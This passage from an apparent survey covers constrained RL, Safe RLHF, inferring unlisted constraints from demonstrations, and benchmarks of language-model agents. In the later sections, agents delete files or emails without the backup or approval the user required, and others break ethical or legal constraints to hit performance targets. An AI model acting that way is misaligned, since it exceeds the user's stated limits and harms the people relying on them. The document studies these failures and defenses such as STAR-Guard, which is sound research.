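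The MMLU results make the boundaries look more precise than they are. In another test, the program replaced the next token with "Sorry" whenever it detected a violation, and Ministral's MMLU accuracy fell to 28.5 percent. This suggests that its boundaries exclude many harmless questions, though the model still chose the right letter on such questions with the gentler edits. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so it does not measure whether longer answers make sense, and Chen and colleagues report that the edits made Ministral's text incoherent under many attacks. They add that many boundaries stayed inactive during training and that the method has no formal guarantee.

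### Constrained training in 2025 and 2026

Several later methods change the form of Safe RLHF's limit or when it applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method that requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method keeps the language model fixed and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

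Other work applies learned costs or multipliers to problems that run over many steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses preference labels to learn a cost for each state and action, whereas Safe RLHF assigns one cost to a whole answer. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The robot practices in a learned simulation of its surroundings, and training compares several attempts at the same task.

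SafeDojo scales rewards and costs separately before combining them with a multiplier, $\lambda$. Suppose that several attempts earn the same reward but have different costs. If training first computes the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost and then divides by the spread of the results, $\lambda$ cancels out, so raising it has no effect. Separate scaling allows a higher $\lambda$ to penalize violations more heavily.

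Safe RLHF now serves largely as a baseline and a test problem. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Safe RLHF's objective and one of its released cost models to check whether a new algorithm converges on a model with only 70 million parameters. The fall from 53.08 to 2.45 percent was measured for one model from 2023, on prompts its developers selected. The 51 percent that GPT-4o gave the first-round model does not contradict that result, because the model, the prompts and the judge were all different. Neither figure is much evidence of how the method would work on the far larger models of 2026.

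### Who decides what counts as harm

New York's tax department needed about 300 written rules to govern 11 actions, and nobody could write a comparable list for every paragraph a language model might produce. A learned cost model makes such a list unnecessary and can also score responses to requests that no one anticipated. But people still have to decide in advance what annotators should look for. Working code with a security hole, for example, does not clearly fit any of Dai and colleagues' 14 categories. If annotators labeled such code safe, the cost model would learn to give it a negative cost, which would count toward meeting the limit on harm. PKU-SafeRLHF later expanded the categories to 19 and added three levels of severity.

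The instructions to annotators matter as much as the list. In the serial killer example, Dai and colleagues treat a plain refusal as the safer answer. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a successor for models that handle images, has annotators rate a simple refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a useful alternative or tries to reduce the harm. Cost models trained on the two sets of labels would score the same refusal differently, even though neither contains an explicit rule about refusals.

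The examples may leave gaps even within a listed category. Discrimination was on the list from the start, and the first-round model would not openly judge government officials by race. But it wrote a Python program that did so when the researchers asked for one. They then added such prompts to the next round, just as engineers would add missing rules to an incomplete list.

SaP requires no category names, but the labels it learns from can still depend on them. Chen and colleagues fitted one set of boundaries to the 333,963 labeled question-answer pairs in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), using only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". One boundary came to respond mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying. The training labels did not distinguish these harms from each other, but the boundaries could separate only harms that annotators had already marked as unsafe using the same 14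 categories.

A learned cost is also harder for an outsider to check than a road standard or a written tax rule. A limit of −3 has no meaning without the cost model that produces the scores. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round, so a limit of −3 did not necessarily set the same standard in the second round as in the third.

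## Inferring unlisted constraints from how people behave

A CMDP guarantees only that a policy meets the limits someone supplied. If no cost function counts a harm, a policy can satisfy every constraint and still cause that harm on every run. Lindner, Chen and colleagues write in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) that earlier work on safe reinforcement learning typically assumes fully known constraints.

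Suppose the delivery robot gets a third route, through a garden. This route has a reward of 12 and a listed cost of 0, because the designers counted only trips through the corridor where people walk. Each trip also does 1 unit of damage to the flower beds, which no cost function includes. The solver sends the robot through the garden every time, so the robot earns 12 per trip and uses none of its corridor budget. The Lagrange multiplier falls to 0 during training, which gives the designers no sign of the damage. If they add a second cost for damage, with a limit of 0, the best policy is again the mixture of fast and slow routes that earns 5.5.

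A listed constraint can increase an unlisted harm. If the garden route earned 9 instead of 12, a robot with no constraints would always take the fast route, which earns 10, and never touch the flowers. With the corridor budget of 0.25, the best policy takes the garden route on three trips in four.

Adding the second cost requires someone to think of the flowers. Someone also had to think of each of New York's hand-written tax rules and each harm category behind a chatbot's cost model. But human couriers would probably walk around flower beds without being told to, so their behavior contains information that the list lacks. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. A simulator rewards agents for reaching a goal quickly, and the lower bridge is shorter, but in the real world there is a lion on it. An observer who sees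 an expert take the longer way can infer that the lower bridge should be avoided, even without knowing about the lion.

### Which paths should people have taken?

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. Inverse reinforcement learning normally estimates a reward function from behavior. This algorithm instead takes the reward as known and looks for the constraints that best explain why people passed up high-reward paths.

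It assumes that people choose better paths more often, though not always the best one. For a set of constraints $C$, a path $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

if $C$ allows it, and 0 otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly people prefer better paths, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all the paths that $C$ allows. The likelihood of $N$ independent observed paths is then

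$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{\beta R(\xi_i)},$$

as long as $C$ forbids none of them. The product on the right is the same for every such $C$, so the best explanation is the one with the smallest $Z(C)$. It forbids the paths that people would have been most likely to take, but none that they did take.

Suppose ten human couriers are allowed to use the corridor, and all ten take it. Let $\beta$ be 0.5, so that 2 extra points of reward make a path 2.7 times as likely. The table shows the predicted share of trips on each route and the KL divergence between the observed trips and the prediction.

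| Forbidden | Garden | Corridor | Slow route | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 27% | 1% | 1.33 |
| Garden | 0% | 95% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Garden and slow route | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

If nothing were forbidden, the chance that all ten couriers would avoid the garden would be about 3 in a million. If the garden were forbidden, the observed trips would be about 355,000 times as likely. Nobody took the slow route either, but forbidding it instead would make the trips only 14 percent more likely, because couriers would rarely choose it anyway.

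### Deciding when to stop

Forbidding another unused path always raises the likelihood of the observed behavior, so maximizing likelihood alone would forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only small constraints, each of which rules out one state, one action or one feature, such as walking on grass. Their algorithm adds these one at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability.

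Finding the best combination of several constraints is NP-hard, but the first three constraints this greedy method chooses are guaranteed to remove at least 70 percent as much probability as the best three would. For any number of constraints, the method removes at least 63 percent as much as the best set of that size.

The algorithm stops when the next constraint would reduce the KL divergence by no more than a threshold, which Scobee and Sastry set at 0.1. In the example, forbidding the garden reduces the divergence by 1.28, so the algorithm accepts that constraint. Forbidding the slow route would then reduce it by only 0.05, so the algorithm stops with the right answer.

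However, the divergence depends only on the proportions of observed paths, not their number. A single courier who took the corridor would produce the same table, and the algorithm would forbid the garden, although 28 percent of couriers would avoid it even if it were allowed. The threshold therefore gives little protection when there are few observations.

### A grid and a room

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid in which an agent could move in eight directions and tried to reach a goal by a short path. Given 100 simulated paths, the algorithm correctly identified constraints on a feature, an action and some states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the goal would almost never make that move anyway. False constraints became rarer with more paths and more common with lower thresholds. The test favored the algorithm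 because the simulated agents chose paths exactly as the formula assumes.

The second test used 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into squares one foot wide. They had no reward function for walking, so they estimated one from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm then found an obstacle in the middle of the room. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered, because the squares it had already forbidden made people unlikely to visit them. It also forbade three squares that were clear. A lower threshold might have filled in the missing squares but would probably have added more false ones.

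The method needed recordings from before the obstacle was there. In the garden example, we would need to have watched couriers before anyone planted the flowers, or to know in some other way how much they value a shortcut.

The method also requires every recorded path to obey the constraint. If one courier in a thousand cuts through the flower beds, the algorithm cannot infer that the beds are forbidden. For the same reason, it cannot infer a budget. Couriers who may use the corridor on only one trip in four still use it, so the algorithm treats the corridor as unrestricted.

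### What behavior leaves open

A place that nobody visits may be forbidden, but it may also be unattractive, like the slow route, or missing from a small sample. To account for this uncertainty, *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) treats the states in the demonstrations as known to be allowed, and the states on other high-reward paths as unlabeled instead of forbidden. Methods for such data often assume that the labeled examples are a random sample of all the allowed ones. That assumption is doubtful for couriers, who visit only the places on their way.

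Constraints that apply only in rare situations are even harder to infer. Suppose couriers wait outside a hall whenever a school group is crossing it, which happens on one trip in 10,000. A hundred recorded trips have only about a 1 percent chance of including such a case. People also avoid only the dangers they know about. If a floor panel gives way once in 100,000 crossings and nobody has noticed, couriers will walk over it, and a method that infers constraints from their behavior will classify the panel as safe.

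Even a constraint that clearly affects behavior can be hard to interpret. In an example from Scobee and Sastry, cars on a certain road never exceed 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, and never accelerate faster than 4 m/s², because their engines can't. A designer who applies these limits to a car with a stronger engine should keep the first and drop the second, but the driving data doesn't show which limit comes from the law and which from the engine.

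Couriers who avoid a garden may be following a rule against crossing it, or they may dislike walking on soil. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behavior. Most methods therefore assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior. If the assumed reward is wrong, the algorithm will infer a false constraint to account for the error.

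Even when the constraints are known, the reward can be hard to infer from behavior. Without constraints, and under a standard model of noisy choice, behavior determines the reward except for certain changes that leave every choice the same. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this fails when a limit is binding. If a budget caps corridor trips at one in four, a courier who slightly prefers the corridor and one who strongly prefers it may both use it exactly that often. An observer could tell them apart only after the budget changed.

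### States that are already lost

A different ambiguity remains even with unlimited data and a known reward. An expert driver never hits a tree, but also never reaches a position and speed from which hitting one is unavoidable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an expert who avoids only the trees has the same optimal policies as one who also avoids every such state. The expert's driving therefore cannot reveal which of the two sets is the actual constraint. The paper also shows that an idealized learning method recovers the larger set.

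The water tank's shield excluded this same set, but here the learner infers it from behavior instead of calculating it. The set is useful as long as the system stays the same, because the learner can use it to detect trouble before a violation. But the set depends on how the system moves. In the small tank, a careful operator may open the valve at level 6. If a new valve has to stay open for four steps instead of three, opening it at level 6 makes the tank overflow, but a constraint learned from records from the old valve would still allow it.

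Qadri and colleagues warn that a learned constraint may not carry over directly to a different machine, even if the underlying rule, such as "don't hit trees", is the same for both. Designers who want to reuse a constraint therefore need to know more than what the original expert avoided.

### Constraints as neural networks

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm checks every state and action separately, which is impossible for a robot with continuous sensor readings. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, which gives a number near 1 for allowed state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. Training alternates between two steps. A simulated robot first learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint, using a Lagrange multiplier. The constraint network then changes in the direction

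$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\zeta(\tau_i)\;-\;\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla\log\zeta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where $\tau_i$ are the expert's runs, $\hat\tau_j$ are the robot's, and $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the network's values over a run. The first term raises $\zeta$ where the expert goes, and the second lowers it where the robot goes. The two cancel where both behave alike, so the network learns to forbid what only the robot does. An extra term pushes values toward 1 to discourage unnecessary constraints.

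In one test, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto one of the golden tiles on a track. The designers wanted the agent to go around the track, but an unconstrained agent earned more by moving back and forth on one tile. With the learned constraint, the agent went around as the expert did.

The researchers also trained a two-legged runner and the four-legged Ant, whose state has 113 dimensions. Walking backward was easier than walking forward for both, but the expert never went more than 3 units behind the starting point. Agents trained with the learned constraints matched the expert's performance while staying within this limit. An adapted imitation method did equally well.

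The methods' results diverged when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots, Point and an Ant with two disabled legs. Both robots reached expert-level performance with the new method's constraint. Constraints from the imitation method and from a simple classifier also prevented violations, but they ruled out so much else that the robots earned less reward than with no constraint.

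The researchers trained the constraint network on Ant's horizontal position alone before transferring it to Point, because Point has no legs or joints. They could do this because they knew the hidden rule was about position. Someone who did not know the rule would have had to guess which measurements mattered. The rule was also a simple boundary that applied equally to every robot, so this result does not contradict Qadri and colleagues' warning about more complicated cases.

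### Learning from people with different goals

Watching people with different goals can help distinguish a forbidden path from an unattractive one. A courier headed for the east exit has no reason to cross a garden on the west side, but if a courier who would save time by crossing it also goes around, the garden may be off limits. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a method of this type, which looks for one constraint that separates the states the learner visits from those the expert visits across several tasks. The method requires the reward for each task.

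Lindner and colleagues drop that requirement. They describe each demonstrated policy $\pi_i$ by a list of numbers, $f(\pi_i)$, that gives the expected discounted total of each feature, such as speed or time spent too close to another car. They assume that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features. If each demonstrator stays within every budget, so does any policy whose features are an average of theirs:

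$$f(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,f(\pi_i),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The policies that satisfy this equation form the inferred safe set. Suppose one courier takes the corridor on a quarter of all trips and another never takes it. Any share from 0 to 25 percent is then safe, so the method can infer a budget for corridor use. It also infers a ban on entering the garden, because neither courier goes there.

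That last conclusion depends on a feature that counts garden trips. If the only feature counts corridor trips, the garden and the slow route both have a value of 0, and the robot tramples the flowers while staying inside the inferred safe set. The designers no longer have to know that garden trips are harmful, but they still need a feature that distinguishes the garden from other routes.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars at an intersection. It learned from cars that turned left or right and then had to control a car that went straight ahead. The car drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also performed well. In a second test, the method learned from driving in defensive traffic and then drove safely in aggressive traffic. Imitating the best available demonstration failed in both tests, because no car had gone straight in the first test's demonstrations,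 and the driving demonstrated in the second was unsafe in aggressive traffic. Inferring a reward instead of constraints usually avoided crashes but led to speeding and driving too close to other cars.

The demonstrations came from an optimizer, not human drivers. The designers had also built the most obvious dangers into the features, which included separate indicators for crashing and leaving the road. This may partly explain why the constraints carried over to new traffic, since a limit on crashes, unlike a list of positions to avoid, means the same thing whatever the other cars do.

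Chen and colleagues' safety boundaries for language models build on this work. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also drops the assumption that everyone shares one known reward. Its method repeatedly sorts demonstrations into groups and estimates each group's preferences and the constraints common to all groups. This could help distinguish some couriers' dislike of soil from a rule that applies to everyone, if the recordings include people with sufficiently different preferences.

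### Inferring violations without committing them

Anwar and colleagues' robot learns which actions the expert avoids by trying them itself, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Another method could learn from recordings of unsafe behavior, but someone has to produce those recordings. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations.

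The method first learns a rough model of the robot's movements from the expert's data. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and uses the model to predict the results. If a changed run would have a higher total reward than the original, including the estimated value of the state where it ends, the method labels it as a violation, because an optimal expert would have taken the better path if it had been allowed. This inference is valid if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact. If couriers have never noticed a shortcut through a garden, for example, the method will still treat the shortcut as forbidden.

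Zhang, Chou and Chiu tested the method on four mazes with hidden obstacles. On average, the true and inferred unsafe regions shared 71 percent of the area they covered together, compared with 43 percent for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also uses data that may contain violations. Robots that planned routes with the new method's constraints spent 4 to 9 percent of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21 percent for ICSDICE. Even robots with the true map cut corners in three of the mazes, so some of the remaining violations came from imprecise steering.

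On five walking and running tasks, the method reduced violations by 35 to 97 percent compared with ICSDICE. On the Ant task, average violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps, though reward also fell by about 10 percent. In another version of Ant, with a wall behind the agent, the agent still broke the rule on 15 of every 1,000 steps.

A designer who knows the form of the rule can infer it from much less data. In another experiment, the only unknown was the position of a wall, whose true value was −3. From a single demonstration, a related method estimated the position as −2.98 for the two-legged runner and −2.05 for Ant. The Ant estimate is inaccurate but safe, since it would stop the robot before it reached the wall. ICSDICE, given the same form of constraint and more data, estimated −3.99 for Ant, which would let the robot go almost a full unit too far.

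Zhang and colleagues say that their method still depends on a known reward, on settings chosen separately for each environment, and on a model that may be wrong in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Violations are also still too frequent for a hard constraint. These are the strongest recent results for learning from safe data alone, but they come from simulations. The researchers knew the hidden rule and could count how often the robot broke it, which a designer who needs to infer the constraint can't do.

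### A cost on change itself

A designer can penalize side effects in general instead of trying to find every harm. The agent compares the state of the world after its actions with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing, and loses $\mu$ points for each difference. Trampling a flower bed then lowers the score even if the designer didn't anticipate it. With the corridor budget still in force, the robot avoids the garden if $12-\mu$ is less than the 4 points it can earn on the slow route, so $\mu$ must be above 8.

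But the delivery itself also changes the world. If the delivered parcel counts as one difference, the slow route scores $4-\mu$. Any penalty large enough to protect the garden then makes the slow route worse than staying at home. The designer has to exempt the parcel, which means listing the intended changes instead of the forbidden ones. The best argument for this approach is that the list of intended changes is often much shorter.

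The designer also has to choose the baseline, the weight of the penalty and a measure of difference. The measure can count only what the state describes, so a robot whose map contains no flowers will not register damage to them. It also has to distinguish important changes from trivial ones, or the robot may treat a footprint as seriously as a broken vase. Some harms, such as filming people through their windows, leave little physical trace, so the measure may miss them.

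### Caution and questions

A robot can also treat everything outside its experience as forbidden. Lindner and colleagues construct a safe set this way and prove that it is the largest set the demonstrations can guarantee to be safe. Any policy outside it would violate some possible constraints that fit all the demonstrations. However, the robot also rejects harmless actions that nobody has demonstrated. When the optimizer in the driving experiment could not find a policy inside the safe set, the car stopped before the intersection and received no reward. This approach needs safe demonstrations and suitable features in advance, and it is practical only where standing still is safe.

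Asking a person avoids some of that waste. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the garden is off limits, and it loses 1 point in time by asking. If it asks, it takes the garden when allowed and otherwise uses the mixture that earns 5.5, for an average of $0.9\times12+0.1\times5.5-1=10.35$. If it goes ahead without asking, it averages 12 minus a tenth of the harm from a violation, measured in points. Asking is therefore better if that harm exceeds 16.5 points.

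The calculation requires someone to supply the 10 percent and the seriousness of the harm. The original robot's designers set the garden's cost to 0 with no uncertainty, so asking a question only loses that robot a point. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model agents, describes agents that receive their goals, constraints and budgets from human oversight and seek confirmation when their confidence drops. This rule helps only if an agent's confidence drops when it may be missing a constraint. An agent can be certain about the fastest route without knowing that it should consider the flowers.

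The person must also know the answer and have time to give it, and New York's tax staff did not have time for most collection actions. The answer may not come until the robot is halfway through the garden, when turning back would do as much damage as going on.

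## Language model agents: constraints stated long before or disclosed midway

Language model agents are language models that act through tools such as email programs and file systems. People often tell an agent about a constraint, but they may do so long before it matters or after the work has begun. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a weakness of these agents with the example of a user who asks an agent to clean out an inbox and to get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies. After a long conversation about other things, the user asks it to resume the cleaning but doesn't repeat the condition, and the agent starts deleting emails without approval.

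New York's tax rules became lists of permitted actions, and a chatbot's harm limit became a learned cost, but the inbox rule is only a sentence in a conversation. Usually no cost function counts violations of it, and no solver or shield prevents them. The agent follows the rule only if the model takes that sentence into account when generating the next action. The user can also add, change or withdraw rules at any time, whereas a CMDP's limits are all set at the start.

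### Proposals to use CMDPs

Some researchers want to give these agents explicit budgets. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, propose an agent architecture based on the CMDP, with separate costs for risks such as privacy leaks, irreversible actions and overuse of resources. At each step the agent chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\;\Big[Q_R(s_t,a)+\sum_k\lambda_k\big(d_k-Q_{C_k}(s_t,a)\big)\Big],$$

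where $Q_R$ and $Q_{C_k}$ are the estimated totals of reward and of cost $k$, and $d_k$ is the budget. The agent adjusts each Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k$ as it goes, using the estimated cost. A separate filter blocks unsafe plans before the agent carries them out.

If $Q_{C_k}$ has its usual meaning of expected future cost, this rule ignores the costs the agent has already incurred. For example, if an agent has used 80 of a budget of 100 and expects to use another 50, the rule compares 50 with 100 and lowers the multiplier, even though the expected total is 130. The agent would have to track past costs through state augmentation and subtract them from the budget. Su and colleagues offer the architecture as a blueprint, so its value for real agents is still untested.

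Qi and colleagues also present CMDPs as a way to formalize safety for agents, but they note that the mathematics mainly applies to agents trained with reinforcement learning, and some agents are ordinary language models with a prompt and a set of tools. For agents that are trained this way, they expect constrained training to make violations rarer and run-time checks to catch the rest. With either proposal, someone still has to turn an instruction such as "ask before deleting" into a cost or a check while the agent is already working.

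### Rules left in earlier history

Shen and colleagues built SCARBench to measure how often agents overlook earlier rules. It has 103 scenarios involving email, files, finance, calendars and devices, network requests, and scripts. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a task with one safety rule and later asks it to resume the task. For example, the agent must back up a file of experimental data before deleting it, and it has tools for both.

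Each scenario has four versions, for a total of 412. The user resumes the task after either a short history or a harmless conversation of 56 to 160 messages, and either repeats the rule or doesn't. In the file scenario, the long conversation turns to the literature of Kyoto and Bauhaus architecture. Programs then check the agent's actions and the final state of the files, so a backup made after the deletion does not count.

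The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule. The last column counts, with 95 percent confidence intervals, the matched pairs of long-history runs in which the agent was safe only when the user repeated the rule.

| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated | Safe only when repeated |
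|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 11.5 (6.4–17.1) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 8.7 (4.9–13.0) |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 (4.5–14.0) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 6.8 (3.3–11.4) |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 (5.6–13.0) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 | 27.8 (21.6–34.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 8.5 (4.3–13.4) |

GPT-5.5 broke the backup rule in 12.4 percent of runs with a long history but in only 1.0 percent of runs with a short one, even though the user said the same thing in both: "resume the earlier task and delete the file." That request could be read as dropping the backup requirement, but its wording alone can't explain the higher rate. The agents were able to do the tasks safely, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which made no meaningful progress in half of its runs with a long history and no reminder.

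The long conversations contain only about 6,000 tokens, and the original rule is still in the text the models receive. Shen and colleagues suggest, only as a possible mechanism, that extra text draws the model's attention away from the rule. All the scenarios use one kind of rule, which requires a certain step before a sensitive action. The results provide little evidence about budgets, or about agents that work for days and replace old messages with summaries.

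### Restoring the rule and checking the action

The rule "no deletion without a backup" has the same form as New York's rule against a levy without a warrant, and STAR-Guard, Shen and colleagues' remedy, handles it in much the same way. As each user message arrives, a language model checks it for rules that should outlast the current exchange. The system stores each rule with the objects it covers, the action that triggers it and a version that a program can check. When the user later starts or resumes a task, the system finds the stored rules that apply and adds them to the request.

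A program then checks each action the agent proposes. If the agent tries to delete the file without a backup, the program makes the backup itself, confirms that it worked and lets the deletion proceed. A backup of some other file doesn't count. If the rule is "never delete audit.log", the program blocks the deletion whatever else the agent has done.

After a long history without a reminder of the rule, STAR-Guard reduced GPT-5.5's unsafe completions from 12.4 percent to zero and raised its safe completions from 76.3 to 94.0 percent. Unsafe completions also fell to zero for GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, to 0.2 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and to 1.2 percent for Qwen-3.6. Llama-3.1-8B still broke the rule in 7.2 percent of runs. Safe completions rose for every model, so STAR-Guard did not reduce violations merely by blocking work.

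Shen and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen3.5-4B, along with simpler remedies.

| Method | Safe completions | Unsafe completions |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| General reminder to follow earlier rules | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| Summary in place of the full conversation | 56.9% | 35.3% |
| Restoring the rule only | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Checking actions only | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Full STAR-Guard | 81.2% | 1.9% |

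Summarizing the history increased unsafe completions, probably because an agent can't recover a rule that the summary leaves out. This is a concern for long-running agents, whose developers often shorten the history to save space.

STAR-Guard guarantees compliance only if the first model detects the rule and translates it correctly, the system later identifies when the rule applies, and every action passes through the check. The benchmark also suits STAR-Guard well, because every benchmark rule requires a prior step that the program can carry out by itself. STAR-Guard's format covers required steps and prohibitions but cannot express a running total such as a spending limit. Like LogicGuard, STAR-Guard lacks the backward computation of the water tank's shield.

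GPT-5.5 committed no violations in 515 runs. If its true violation rate were 0.5 percent and the runs were independent, the chance of this result would still be about 8 percent. The runs are five repetitions of the same 103 scenarios, so they are not fully independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure implies. At a rate of 0.5 percent, an agent that kept working would almost certainly break a rule within 1,000 opportunities.

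### How small risks accumulate

Shen and colleagues prove the general version of this claim. Let $h_k$ be the probability that the agent breaks a rule at its $k$th opportunity, given everything that has happened so far. An opportunity is a moment when a violation is possible, such as a deletion, so most messages don't count. If $h_k$ is at least $\epsilon$ after every history without a violation, the agent gets through each opportunity safely with probability at most $1-\epsilon$. Multiplying these probabilities gives

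$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation in } n \text{ opportunities})\;\ge\;1-(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$, the probability is at least 9.5 percent after 100 opportunities, 63 percent after 1,000 and 99 percent after 5,000. An agent that performs ten sensitive actions a day reaches 1,000 opportunities in 100 days. The opportunities need not be independent, because $h_k$ already accounts for the whole history.

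The lower limit on the risk may also change over time. If $h_k\ge\epsilon_k$ after every safe history, the chance of getting through $n$ opportunities without a violation is at most

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-\epsilon_k)\;\le\;\exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\epsilon_k\Big).$$

If the sum grows without limit, a violation is certain eventually, but it may take a very long time. With a risk of $0.1/k$ at the $k$th opportunity, the chance of a violation is about 53 percent after 1,000 opportunities and only 76 percent after a million.

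An agent may never break a rule even if it risks doing so at every opportunity, because the sum of those risks may be finite. In Shen and colleagues' counterexample, the risk halves each time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, which leaves the agent about a 29 percent chance of never breaking the rule. The premise that the risks have an infinite sum also fails if the agent reaches a situation where it can no longer do harm, or if a reliable check blocks every violation. Resetting the conversation or repeating the rules may also lower the risks enough to make their sum finite.

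An average risk does not satisfy the premise either. If one agent in a thousand breaks the rule every time and the others never do, the average risk at the first opportunity is 0.001, and the chance that a randomly chosen agent breaks it within 1,000 opportunities is still 0.001. The 12.4 percent for GPT-5.5 is an average over scenarios, so it can't replace $\epsilon$ in the formula. Predicting an agent's behavior over a year would require measuring how the risk varies between situations and whether it persists after many safe actions.

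### Remembering a rule and obeying it

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) ask models to recall the rule, a step that SCARBench doesn't include. In their test, StateTrack-Bench, the user states one lasting requirement, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asks ordinary questions that may invite a longer answer. When a model fails, the researchers use a separate copy of the conversation to ask it what the requirement was, so the question can't serve as a reminder in the original.

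Seven models gave 875 answers between the third and twelfth turns, and 79 of those answers failed. In 70 of the failures (88.6 percent), the model could still state the requirement. Gemini-3.1-Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was similar for the other models, at 27 of 32. DeepSeek-v4-Flash had no failures.

The average success rate was 90.9 percent at the third turn and 90.0 percent at the twelfth, so these conversations were too short to show much decline. In a further test of six models, the rate was 94.4 percent at turn 12, 95.8 percent at turn 30 and 90.3 percent at turn 50. At turn 50, the models could state every numerical requirement but met only 79 percent of them. All five failures involved counting something in the answer, so a model may be able to repeat a 50-word limit but miscount the words as it writes.

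The 88.6 percent figure probably overstates how often models disregard rules they remember. An answer had to meet the lasting requirement and answer the current question, so a bad answer that used exactly three bullet points, as required, still counted as a failure. The reported results also contain inconsistencies. GPT-5.4-mini has an overall score of 98.4 percent, but its scores for the five kinds of requirement average 89 percent. GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the models tested, although Zhu and Yuan write that no model judged itself. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 93 percent of a sample of 120 answers, so the main finding is more trustworthy than the comparisons between models or kinds of requirement.

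If the finding holds for agents, an agent's answer about whether it remembers a rule is a poor guide to whether it will follow that rule. Putting the rule next to the current request works better, and Zhu and Yuan report that this alone recovered 62 percent of the lost compliance and used 13 percent more tokens.

But a reminder can also keep a model following a rule that the user has withdrawn. In a test with 35 cases in which the user changed the requirement, models with an outdated reminder followed the old requirement 74 percent of the time. That rate fell to zero when the researchers updated the reminder. New York's written tax rules could go out of date in the same way.

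An agent may also break a rule to improve its results. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated work scenarios where ethical, legal or safety constraints conflicted with a performance target. Some versions of the scenarios directly ordered the agent to achieve the outcome, while others only pressured it to perform well. Violation rates ranged from 0.0 to 62.8 percent, and most models had rates of 25 percent or more.

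A reminder may not help much when an agent already takes a rule into account but gives it too little weight. If the penalty is too low, the delivery robot uses the corridor on every trip, even though the cost is part of its score. An agent under pressure to meet a sales target might treat a rule the same way. A check that blocks the action would work in both cases, provided that someone has written the rule in a form the check can use.

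### Constraints disclosed step by step

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 307 household tasks a hidden list of constraints, most of which the agent can't know at the start. Some concern the home, such as having no iron, and others concern the user, such as a dislike of tools that produce high heat. In the main test, a task has about 20 home constraints and 22 user constraints.

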